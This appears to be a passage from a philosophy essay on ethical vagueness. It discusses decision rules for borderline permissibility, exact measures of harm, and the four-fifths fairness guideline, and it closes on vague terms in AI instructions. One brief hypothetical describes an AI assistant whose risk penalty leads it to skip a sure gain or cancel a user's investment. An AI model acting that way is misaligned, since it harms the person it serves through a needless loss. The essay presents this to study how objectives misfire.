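Darryl has to do something when his phone buzzes, whatever makes 31 seconds a borderline case, and he needs a rule for choosing when different sharpenings of "permissible" rank his options differently. Take the same three sharpenings as before, with limits at 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and suppose Darryl has a third option, which is to answer the 31-second message while glancing up every few seconds. His reply would be worse, but he would neglect his daughter less.

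| Option | Limit at 20 seconds | Limit at 30 seconds | Limit at 40 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer the message | −6 | −6 | 4 | −8/3 |
| Answer while glancing up | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1/3 |

Someone who gives the sharpenings equal weight and maximises expected value will glance up. The exact weights don't matter much. If the 40-second limit has weight *q*, answering is worth 10*q* − 6 and glancing up is worth 4*q* − 1, so glancing up is best for any *q* between 1/4 and 5/6.

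But glancing up isn't best on any sharpening. If the limit is 20 or 30 seconds, Darryl does best to keep watching, and if it is 40, he does best to answer properly. Williams adopts a rule that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice, which allows an option if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Under Caprice, Darryl may keep watching or answer, but he may not glance up. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, which requires Darryl to choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. He then has a one-third chance of answering and a two-thirds chance of continuing to watch.

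Expected value also depends on how much is at stake. 80,000 Hours' *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) gives the example of speeding round a blind corner, which is wrong even though you probably won't hit anyone, because hitting someone would be so bad. Caprice ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the penalty for acting impermissibly rises from 10 to 1,000. Answering now then scores −996 on two sharpenings, but it is still best if the limit is 40 seconds, so Caprice still allows it and Randomize still gives it a one-third chance.

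Williams suggests a partial remedy. An act might be permissible in a thin sense but still reckless, and one could avoid recklessness by following Isaac Levi's rule of taking the permissible option whose worst score is highest. Under this rule, Darryl would keep watching. He would also keep watching if the message were worth 9.99 and the penalty were 10, which seems too cautious.

Levi developed his rule for ordinary uncertainty, and his sets of probabilities and utilities include all weighted averages of their members. Caprice forbids the compromise of glancing up only because Williams's sets leave these averages out. If the averages were included, glancing up would be permissible, since it is best when the members are weighted equally.

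### Maximising expected moral value

In *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, Billy Dunaway (2017) argues that people can't avoid ethical vagueness and so need a way to reason about it. He thinks maximising expected moral value is an attractive way to do this. It gives a definite answer about what someone rationally ought to do, even in a borderline case. But he also argues that the answer depends on which theory of vagueness is true.

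How confident Darryl should be that a 31-second diversion is permissible depends on which theory of vagueness is right. An epistemicist, who thinks there is a sharp but hidden limit, can spread her confidence over the places where it might lie. According to Williams, a philosopher who thinks borderline claims are neither true nor false should have no confidence in them or in their negations. One who thinks they are both true and false should have full confidence in both, and one who thinks truth comes in degrees should match her confidence to the claim's degree of truth.

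If it is true to degree 2/3 that answering is impermissible, answering is worth 4 − 10 × 2/3 = −8/3, the same as for an epistemicist with equal confidence in the three limits. Theories on which a claim can be neither true nor false, or both, are harder to apply. Darryl could describe answering as worth 4, minus 10 if it is impermissible, or as worth −6, plus 10 if it is permissible. These descriptions are equivalent in ordinary logic. But if he has no confidence that answering is permissible and none that it is impermissible, the first description gives 4 and the second gives −6. If he has full confidence in both claims, the first gives −6 and the second gives 4. He has to choose a description before he can calculate the value of answering, and his desire to act permissibly doesn't seem to give him a reason to prefer one.

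An epistemicist faces a different problem, which Williams explains with a simple moral rule: an outcome has value 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. You can either bring about a borderline outcome, which you think is equally likely to have or lack the feature, or do something with an expected value of 0.8.

If your uncertainty is factual, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5, and you know that you should choose the alternative. But suppose your uncertainty is moral, and that moral uncertainty doesn't affect what you should do, as Williams believes and as Harman argued in the case of Bob's driving lessons. Then the borderline outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and you should choose it if it is worth 1 and reject it if it is worth 0. Since you can't know which it is worth, you can't know what you should do.

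Williams leans towards calling the uncertainty factual, because you know the moral rule and are unsure only how it applies. But you may know every detail of the outcome and still not know its value, which sounds like moral uncertainty. He knows of no decisive argument either way. The factual reading seems right when the vague word comes from a promise, as when a father who promised not to work at the weekend is unsure whether answering an email counts as work. It is less convincing for "permissible", because someone who knows only that he mustn't do what is impermissible knows hardly any morality.

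What Darryl should do depends on whether his uncertainty is factual or moral. If it is factual, an epistemicist can recommend the compromise of glancing up. If it is moral and he should set it aside, he should do whatever is best given the real limit, which is either to watch or to answer. So someone who believes in exact limits and does not rely on Caprice may still have to reject the compromise.

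### Permission without ordinary logic

Philosophers who revise logic can also apply their theories directly to permissibility. Suppose the woman with the bag of goods can turn left to one charity shop or right to the other, and it is borderline which way she ought to turn. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, then it is true neither that turning left is permissible nor that it is impermissible. The same goes for turning right. A rule that allows only what is truly permissible would then forbid both turns, and a rule that forbids only what is truly impermissible would allow both. If borderline claims are instead both true and false, the first rule would allow both turns and the second would forbid both.

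Williams thinks these philosophers should choose whichever rule allows both turns, because such a rule is meant to give advice that people can follow. She can follow advice to take either turn, but not advice to take neither. However, a rule this lenient also lets you bring the bower bird the greenish-blue fork when you could bring the blue spoon.

Degrees of truth avoid this. If you do whatever is permissible to the highest degree, you will bring the spoon rather than the fork, and the fork rather than a red knife. Williams considers this the best of the nonclassical rules. But it has an unwelcome result in the park. It is true to degree 2/3 that watching is Darryl's best option, true to degree 1/3 that answering is, and not true to any degree that glancing up is. Under this rule, then, he should keep watching, although applying the same degrees to the values of his options favours glancing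 up.

Williams points out that the parallel rule for ordinary uncertainty, to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, is well known to be wrong. In an example of Frank Jackson's, a doctor can give her patient a drug that will partly cure him, or choose between two others, one of which would cure him completely while the other would kill him. She can't tell which is which, so she should give the partial cure, even though she is certain that it isn't the best of the three. Glancing up is the same kind of option, so someone who believes in degrees of truth would do better to apply them to how good each option is than to whether it is permissible.

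### Whether being borderline is like being probable

Averaging the scores requires weights that behave like probabilities. Someone can accept such weights without being an epistemicist. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron think the world itself can leave it unsettled whether flooding will halt the trains tomorrow, and that ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude. Williams thinks extending this view to morality is the best hope for treating borderline moral cases as ordinary uncertainty, because it doesn't require the meanings of moral words to shift with usage. On this view, Darryl could glance up without believing in a hidden limit.

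Williams's reservation about it draws on a suggestion of Hartry Field's. If someone who believes the limit is unsettled has the same degrees of confidence as someone who believes it is hidden, and acts the same way, it is hard to say what they disagree about. Field suggests that they differ in their attitudes to borderline claims. On the view Spencer describes as inspired by Field, Darryl would have zero confidence that his diversion is permissible and zero confidence that it isn't. The usual averaging then fails, because even an option worth 2 on every sharpening would score 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 = 0. One natural replacement is to judge each option by its worst score, but that always favours caution.

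Stephen Schiffer allows partial belief in borderline claims but denies that it works like probability. Suppose Jim is borderline bald, borderline tall and borderline funny, and you half believe each of these independent claims. If partial belief worked like probability, you should be only one-eighth confident that Jim is bald, tall and funny. Schiffer thinks you should be half confident, since Jim seems about as good a candidate for all three descriptions together as for any one of them.

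The difference can change what someone should do. Suppose you gain 4 from an act but lose 10 if it is harmful, unfair and done without consent. These three conditions are independent, and each is borderline. If your confidence that all three hold is one half, the act is worth 4 − 5 = −1 overall and you should refrain. If it is one eighth, the act is worth 4 − 1.25 = 2.75 and you should go ahead.

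Williams's model supports one eighth, at least if the boundaries of the three words vary independently. The conjunction is then true on one sharpening in eight. Schiffer's answer fits the example better, but it is hard to generalise. If a conjunction always deserved as much confidence as its least credible part, you would have to half believe that Jim is both bald and not bald.

Raz and Chang's test for hard comparisons gives another reason to doubt that borderline status is like probability. With only two options, answering and watching have the same expected value when Darryl is exactly 60 per cent confident that answering is permissible. If borderline cases were like ordinary risks, he would be torn only at that point, and making the message slightly more valuable would be enough to decide it. But an extra pound for one of the two charity shops doesn't help someone choose between them.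 This is good evidence against a single exact probability for conflicts of value. It is less clearly evidence about Darryl, because a father who was torn about 31 seconds might well be persuaded by a somewhat more important message.

Susanna Rinard thinks that when an uncertain person's state of mind has to be represented by a set of probabilities, it is indeterminate which beliefs she has. As Williams reads her, this makes it indeterminate how the person should act when members of the set favour different options. On this view, Darryl clearly should not glance up, but it is indeterminate whether he should watch or answer. Under Caprice, both are clearly permissible. Rinard's account seems more faithful to the vagueness of "permissible", but Darryl asked what to do because it was borderline what he ought to do, and he would learn only that the answer to his question is borderline too.

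### Choices over time

Caprice also has problems with sequences of choices. In Williams's story, a broker offers Alpha the chance to invest for Omega's benefit before Alpha enters the Cabinet. Investing is better than refusing if Alpha is Omega (100 against 10) and worse if he isn't (−100 against −90), so Caprice allows him to do either.

Williams imagines making the offer to many duplicates of Alpha, or repeatedly to Alpha himself, wiping his memory each time. Alpha might always invest or always refuse, however large the prize. He might invest only when the prize passes some threshold, as he would if he averaged the scores. Or he might sometimes invest and sometimes refuse, even when the prize is the same. Williams argues that this last pattern is the only one left for people who think identity is what matters in survival and who reject both epistemicism and degrees of truth. In the published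 version of his paper, he offers the argument only as a reason to explore the pattern, and warns that his conclusions about survival may not apply to other kinds of indeterminacy.

Now suppose that Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and return half the money, enough for a mediocre party worth 5. If Alpha is Omega, cancelling scores 5 and declining scores 100. If he isn't, cancelling scores −95 and declining scores −100. Caprice again allows either choice. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he ends up with 5 or −95, when he could have had 10 or −90 by refusing at the start. He is 5 units worse off whether or not he is Omega. If he tossed a fair coin for each choice, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

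Williams solves this problem by discarding, after each act, the sharpenings on which that act wasn't best. Only the remaining ones count towards the next choice. Suppose that Darryl can only watch or answer, and that a 25-second message arrives after the 31-second one. If he answered the 31-second message, only the 40-second limit remains, so he must answer the 25-second one too. If he kept watching, the limits at 20 and 30 remain, and he answers with a chance of one half. His overall chance of answering the 25-second message is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as if the 31-second message had never come.

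Williams finds some support for this in how people respond to a sorites series. In a series of 99 borderline patches running from red to orange, the boundary might fall in any of 100 places. Someone who follows the rule will almost certainly call the first patch red, and each time she says "red" she rules out one possible boundary. She has only a one in ten chance of calling the first 90 patches red, but if she does, the chance that she will call the next one red is still 9/10, even though it is distinctly orange. This captures the pressure people feel to repeat their last answer. But people who switch to "orange" often want to take back their previous few answers too, and Williams admits that his model doesn't easily explain that.

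Adam Elga found a harder case. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit, to wait five minutes and then decide. Waiting looks obviously right, since he gives up nothing. But Alpha knows he follows Randomize, so he expects to be equally likely to invest or refuse. If he is Omega, waiting is worth (100 + 10)/2 + 1 = 56, and if he isn't, it is worth (−100 − 90)/2 + 1 = −94.

| Option | Alpha is Omega | Alpha isn't Omega |
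|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse now | 10 | −90 |
| Wait, then choose at random | 56 | −94 |
| Wait, then invest | 101 | −99 |
| Wait, then refuse | 11 | −89 |

If Alpha compares only the first three options, waiting is never best and Caprice forbids it. But if he could choose a whole plan in advance, each of the best plans would begin with waiting. Williams accepts that Alpha should wait and tries to reconcile his theory with this.

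One repair is to let Alpha plan ahead. He is allowed to plan now either to wait and then invest or to wait and then refuse. But waiting might bring only a chance of a better offer, which could depend on something as remote as a vote at the United Nations, and nobody can plan for every such contingency. Williams therefore supposes that for each sharpening there is a best complete plan, covering every situation Alpha might meet. At each step, Alpha only has to choose something that fits at least one of the plans still open to him, without adopting any of them in full. The drawback is that people normally explain their actions by their desires and the options in front of them, not by how those actions fit into a vast plan they have never formulated.

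The other repair is for Alpha to make up his mind. Suppose he expects to act rationally in five minutes. On the sharpening where he is Omega, investing is rational, so he should be certain that he will invest, and waiting scores 101. On the sharpening where he is not, he should be certain that he will refuse, and waiting scores −89. Waiting is best on both. For this to work when Alpha looks back on his choices as well as when he looks ahead, the choice has to change what he believes. By investing, he comes to believe that he is Omega, though he knows he might just as easily have come to believe that he is not.

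In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams builds his account of moral decisions on this idea. If it is borderline whether your words at the party amounted to a promise, you may vote for Mary or not, but you must make a judgement and keep to it when similar cases arise. Anyone who criticises you has to take a side on the borderline question, and her side is as arbitrary as yours. Williams argues that such choices are uncomfortable because, even if you think you voted rightly, you know you got there by an unreliable process. Likewise, a good person brings the bower bird the spoon because it is the only reliable way to keep the promise.

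The idea is less attractive when Darryl answers his message and thereby comes to believe he was permitted to. That is hard to distinguish from drawing the line at 31 seconds just because he has looked away for that long. Williams can reply that Darryl must now accept the same limit on other occasions, even inconvenient ones. This stops him from changing his standards to suit himself, but it gives him no better reason for the first judgement.

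In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss also objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. She defends the view that no rule of rationality is essentially about how a person's states at different times fit together. On that view, what Alpha should do now can't depend on which sharpenings he struck off yesterday, unless the record has left some trace in his present state of mind. Making up one's mind seems to meet this condition, because Alpha's earlier choice leaves him with a belief, but it is not obvious that a record that only keeps his actions consistent does.

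### The rule against compromise

Williams's theory also forbids Alpha to toss a coin. If the broker will pay him 1 unit to let a fair coin decide whether he invests, tossing it scores 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't. Alpha has no later decision to make, so neither repair applies, and tossing the coin is never best. But the theory permits him to wait five minutes and then choose at random, with the same chances of each outcome. Williams calls this preference for deciding in person "both intriguing and puzzling", and defends it by arguing that someone who tosses a coin hasn't made up his mind and so has no protection against the broker's next offer.

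Caprice has odd results in everyday cases too. Williams treats conflicts between values as a kind of indeterminacy, so the rule should apply to the woman's choice between the two charity shops. Suppose she can also divide her goods equally between them, and each extra pound does as much good as the one before. She should then give everything to the arts shop on any sharpening where art matters more, and everything to the other shop on any sharpening where shelter matters more. Unless the values are exactly tied on some sharpening, Caprice forbids her to divide the goods, even though many thoughtful people would do so.

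The rule is hardest to accept in Williams's example of a patient on the border between life and death. The doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If the patient is definitely alive or definitely dead and the doctors merely don't know which, the cheap treatment may be a sensible compromise, because it gives him some chance and leaves most of the money for other people. The table shows this with invented numbers.

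| Treatment | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Cheap | 7 | −1 | 3 |

But if it is indeterminate whether he is alive, the cheap treatment is never best. Williams accepts that the doctors must not give it and must choose arbitrarily between the expensive treatment and none.

Williams could reply that the cheap treatment is bound to be a mistake, because it either gives a living patient worse care than he should have or wastes money on a dead one. But the same is true of the partial cure in Jackson's example, and the doctor there should clearly give it. So Williams has to rely on his claim that the columns can be combined when the answer is merely unknown but not when nothing settles it. Yet Randomize itself depends on what share of the sharpenings favours each option. If the patient is alive on half of them,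 a doctor who follows the rule gives the expensive treatment half the time. She averages 5 if he is alive and −4 if he is dead, and she would do better in both cases by always giving the cheap treatment. The same happens in the park, where Randomize averages −2, −2 and 4/3 on the three sharpenings, while glancing up scores −1, −1 and 3.

Williams would answer that a doctor never chooses a random mixture. She chooses the expensive treatment or none, and once she has judged that the patient is alive, the cheap treatment is plainly worse for him. This fairly describes her position at the bedside, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to tell its doctors in advance how to treat such patients. A hospital that follows Caprice would have to give all of them the expensive treatment or give none of them any treatment.

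In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross suggest a less rigid approach. They object that the dominant theories of choice under uncertainty about values can't be applied to people who give some credence to indeterminate theories of value. On their view, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible preference. If the only permissible preferences are those of someone who counts the patient as fully alive or as fully dead, the cheap treatment is still forbidden. But it also seems permissible to care about a patient on the border of death somewhat less than about one who is clearly alive, and more than about one who is clearly dead. Doctors whose preference is halfway between those two should give the cheap treatment.

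## Replacing harm and fairness with precise measures

A hospital that has to instruct its doctors in advance might prefer an objective with no borderline cases. It can make a vague objective exact in two ways. It can set a threshold for the vague word, as the law does with an age limit of eighteen for pornography, or it can replace the yes-or-no word with a graded quantity for doctors to increase or reduce.

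Darryl could set a threshold, resolving never to look away from his daughter for more than 30 seconds, or he could use a graded quantity, weighing each bit of added risk to her against the value of his messages. The threshold still gives a yes-or-no verdict, which anyone with a stopwatch can check. But it treats 30 and 31 seconds very differently, although the risk is almost the same, and it treats 31 seconds and five minutes alike. The graded quantity keeps these differences in proportion but gives no such verdict, and Darryl can't use it until he has decided how much risk a message is worth.

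### Where harm has borderline cases

On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition. It leaves much unspecified, though it looks exact.

If harm is defined as making someone worse off, any loss counts as a harm, even a slightly cooler cup of tea. Requiring the loss to be significant adds a vague word. The definition also leaves unclear what to compare the act with. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both, though he could have left Batman alone. He clearly harmed Batman compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with what he would otherwise have done.

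Omissions raise the same problem. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple account implies that Batman harmed him, but Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for many years, though, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season, keeping the clubs does look like a harm. These cases are the ends of a sorites series in which Batman has bought Robin clubs once before, twice, three times and so on, and no particular gift seems to turn the next refusal into a harm.

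The Batman examples come from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which responds to the philosopher Ben Bradley. Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and thought philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

### Harm as a cut-off

Beckers and colleagues keep the yes-or-no word and make it exact with a default utility, a level that an outcome must fall below to count as a harm. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

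1. The outcome is worse for her than the default.
2. Performing this act rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has a technical sense here, in which one may hold some of the actual facts fixed when asking what would have happened otherwise. This helps with a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But if we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

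The main example is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car on the highway. It would hit that car within 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take control, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's outcome scores 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the default is 1, both conditions for harm hold, so the car harmed Bob. The first holds because his score of 0.5 is below the default. The second holds because, if we keep fixed that the cars never collided, Bob would have been uninjured had his car not steered into the fence.

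The manufacturer can reply that doing nothing would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues therefore define strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have left the person worse off. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it did not strictly harm Bob. Bob claims he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

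This definition gives an exact verdict once someone supplies the options and the default, but those can have borderline cases too. If the default includes a tip, as it plausibly does in the United States, a customer who leaves none harms the waiter. In European countries where waiters don't expect a tip, the same customer does no harm. In a city where half the customers tip, both the default and the verdict seem borderline. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default, and regard the room for disagreement as an advantage. For example, people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can state their dispute as one about the default. This helps locate a moral disagreement, but it doesn't remove the vagueness, because borderline cases of "harm" become borderline cases of "default".

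### Harm as a quantity

Richens and colleagues take the graded approach. They compare the actual outcome with the outcome of a default action, such as giving no treatment, and count only losses:

harm = the average of max{0, *U*(default outcome) − *U*(actual outcome)}

*U* is the utility to the person affected. The average is over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is the same average with the two utilities swapped. A trivial loss counts as a trivial harm, so nobody has to decide when a loss becomes significant.

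The worked example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills would have survived without it. The scores below count recovery as 1 and death as 0.

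| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Recovery minus harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is their gain in recovery over no treatment. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues think doctors favour Treatment 1. To reflect that preference, they subtract the expected harm again, multiplied by a number λ that represents aversion to causing harm. The last row of the table uses λ = 1.

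The choice of λ can affect practical decisions. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the best dose is 19.3 milligrams a day if λ is 0 and 17.3 if λ is 100. Near the best dose, accepting 2 per cent less improvement in symptoms reduces expected harm by 90 per cent. So a doctor who cares at all about harm should probably give somewhat less than the dose that is best on average, even if she has no exact λ in mind.

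Aversion to causing harm can lead to more deaths, however. Suppose a new version of Treatment 2 cures 85 per cent of patients and kills 15 per cent. Its expected harm is 0.075, so with λ = 1 it scores 0.775 and still loses to Treatment 1, even though five more patients in every hundred die under Treatment 1. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, warns that rules based on counterfactual harm generally have this result when the outcome is death. Some people will accept it because they think killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, while others will think the doctor has her priorities wrong. A hospital has to take a side in this old moral dispute when it sets λ.

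The default action is also hard to specify. Richens and colleagues say that a friend who keeps her golf clubs does no harm, because by default she doesn't give them away, but that a shop clerk does harm by withholding clubs a customer has paid for. If the friend said something that was a borderline case of a promise to give her clubs away, it is also borderline which default applies. Beckers and colleagues add a different objection. A doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a very rare and severe allergic reaction to the drug. The doctor surely harmed the patient, though blamelessly, but if following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition counts some harmless acts as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

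### Exact measures that disagree

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) criticises a simpler measure, the probability that a treatment leaves a patient worse off than the alternative would have. Its invented example has three treatments for tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
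| None | Death (1), for one patient in six | Latent tuberculosis (4), for five in six |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), for half | Cure with side effects (5), for half |
| Weak antibiotics | Multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis (3), for five in six | Cure without side effects (6), for one in six |

Strong antibiotics leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment would. Weak antibiotics leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than strong ones would. So a doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

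The ranges arise because no patient takes two treatments at once, so a trial can't measure how many would have done better on the other treatment. An exact definition of harm can therefore replace a borderline case with a fact that nobody can discover.

The circle arises because the doctor counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses. Richens and colleagues' measure avoids it as long as the default stays the same, since each treatment then has a single score. But the choice of default can decide which treatment scores best. If the utilities are the ranks from 1 to 6, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5. With any positive λ, whichever treatment is the default then scores best, because it does no harm compared with itself and each of the others leaves some patients worse off.

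Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which needs no default and can't rank options in a circle, but does require exact utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Utilities that keep the outcomes in the same order can produce any ranking of the three treatments. When nothing settles how much worse drug-resistant tuberculosis is than the latent kind, each choice of numbers looks like one way of making "harmful" precise, and the hospital is picking among them.

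More recent work still requires such choices. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends counterfactual harm to several possible actions and separates the proportion of people who lose from the amount they lose. The two measures can rank policies differently. If ten people in a hundred lose 1 unit each under one policy, and a single person loses 20 units under another, the first policy harms more people but causes less total harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a decision's expected harm under an AI system's own model of the world, and this definition also relies on a baseline decision.

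### The four-fifths guideline

US employment law stipulates a well-known threshold for fairness. Under a guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a selection procedure shows signs of "adverse impact" if it selects any race, sex or ethnic group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. If the highest rate is 50 per cent, selecting 41 of another group's 100 applicants meets the threshold (41/50 = 0.82), but selecting two fewer does not (39/50 = 0.78).

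Under the version of the guideline for federal contractors, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), enforcement agencies "generally" treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This wording leaves them some discretion, so the guideline doesn't make 0.8 the exact point where unfairness begins.

The numerical line for adverse impact may soon disappear. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent a rule for White House review on 16 October 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, probably including those on adverse impact. The Department of Labor had already rescinded the contractors' version, effective 26 October. But liability for disparate impact comes from the Civil Rights Act, so withdrawing the guidelines alone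 wouldn't remove it, and employers could then face the vague standard without a number to measure against.

An exact ratio also depends on what one counts. Suppose an employer accepts 98 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another. The ratio of acceptance rates is about 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.8. But the employer rejects 20 per cent of the second group and only 2 per cent of the first, a rate ten times as high. Moving the threshold to 0.85 wouldn't settle whether to compare acceptances or rejections, because that choice isn't about where to draw a line.

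### When exact definitions of fairness conflict

Conflicts of this kind can arise without any vagueness. Suppose a court uses a tool that labels defendants as high-risk or low-risk. One definition of fairness requires that the same share of defendants labeled high-risk reoffend in each group. Another requires equal error rates, so that the tool labels as high-risk the same share of reoffenders in each group and the same share of those who don't reoffend.

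The tool might be used on two groups of 100 people, with 50 future reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second. If it labels 80 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of the others in each group as high-risk, its error rates are the same for both groups. In the first group it labels 40 + 10 = 50 people, of whom 80 per cent reoffend. In the second it labels 16 + 16 = 32 people, of whom 50 per cent reoffend, so a high-risk label indicates a lower chance of reoffending there.

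Better design can't fix this. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, *c* for the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *w* for the share of others it wrongly labels. The odds that someone with a high-risk label reoffends are then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *c*/*w*

If *c* and *w* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the odds must differ too. So when the groups reoffend at different rates, no tool that makes some correct and some mistaken high-risk labels can satisfy both definitions.

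The two definitions may be sharpenings of "fair" for someone who has no view about which matters more, and Dougherty's account of words that stand for a cluster of features would fit her case. But someone convinced that only error rates matter disagrees morally with someone who cares only about what the label means, just as a strict Kantian disagrees with people who tolerate the occasional lie. Both still face vagueness when they ask how large a difference between groups is unfair.

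### Going right up to the line

An agent that cares only about staying within a stipulated limit has reason to go right up to it. Suppose each second Darryl spends looking at his phone is worth 0.2 to him, and the risk to his daughter from looking away for *t* seconds counts for 0.005*t*² against that. If he weighs the two, he should stop at 20 seconds, after which the added risk outweighs the benefit of looking longer. If he cares only about staying within 30 seconds, he will use all 30. Once he has exceeded the limit, it gives him no reason to stop at 31 seconds rather than at five minutes.

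An employer who cares only about the four-fifths line is in much the same position. If he has 100 applicants from each of two groups and hires 50 from the first and 39 from the second, he can reach the line by hiring one more from the second, and then has no reason to hire another. He can also pass it by hiring two fewer from the first group, since 39/48 is about 0.81, but this helps nobody in the second. A graded target also allows this, because an employer who wants the ratio as close to 1 as possible can get there by hiring only 39 from each group.

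Going up to a limit isn't always a fault. Spencer's exhausted parent does nothing wrong if she looks away for exactly as long as is permissible. It becomes a problem when the limit stands in for something that matters on both sides of it.

Replacing the line with a graded quantity avoids this problem, but only if it is the right quantity. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises risk, measured as variance, never makes the trade, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. If the penalty is high enough, the assistant cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her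 expected return.

Richens and colleagues also prove a general result about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the act and the outcome, and not on what would otherwise have happened. If the person's utility depends enough on outcomes, then for any such objective, some change in how acts lead to outcomes will make it favour a needlessly harmful act. In the aripiprazole model, for example, penalising variance leads to lower and less harmful doses. But if untreated patients began to vary more than treated ones, the same penalty would lead to doses that do more harm and less good. The theorem assumes their definition of harm, with its default, so someone who rejects that definition need not accept the conclusion. The practical warning that a substitute for harm can fail when conditions change is harder to dismiss, since people usually choose a substitute because it has tracked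 harm in the cases they have seen.

### What a measure leaves out

How much someone gives up by adopting a precise measure depends on what she already wanted. Chappell's test suggests that most people want less harm without having a threshold in mind. If she is one of them, a stipulated threshold distorts her desire. She gives up nothing by adopting a graded measure that weighs losses as she does, though she may not be able to say exactly how she weighs them.

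If Bacon's principle Indifference is true, an exact measure, with or without a threshold, can in principle capture everything a rational person wants. But both definitions of harm then need more work. If the default depends on what Robin was entitled to expect, and entitlement is vague, a rational person can't care for its own sake whether Robin was entitled to the clubs. She would have to replace entitlement with something like how many seasons Batman had bought them.

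If desires inherit vagueness, adopting an exact measure changes what the person wants. A father whose desire allows limits of 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and who sets the limit at 30, keeps one of his three utility functions and discards the other two. He still gets the clear cases right and can now decide about the 31-second message, but his original desire didn't favour that decision. Switching to a graded measure of risk is a bigger change, because all three of his functions have a threshold and a graded measure has none.

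The loss is greatest for someone who cares about permissibility in itself. Darryl's daughter was never in danger during his 31 seconds, so by Richens and colleagues' measure he did her no harm, but he can still hope that he acted permissibly. A stipulated limit of 30 seconds won't settle whether he did. He might sensibly keep the limit anyway, so that he doesn't have to decide again each time his phone buzzes. But the limit would then be a means to acting permissibly, and he would have a reason to lower it if he came to think that 30 seconds was too long.

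## Leaving moral terms vague in written instructions to AI systems

Darryl can revise his 30-second limit because he still has the word "permissible" to check it against. People who write instructions for others can also keep the vague word and rely on whoever applies it to use judgement. Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this when they write long documents about how a model should behave. The documents use words such as "harm", "fair" and "honest", which the models then apply during training and in use.

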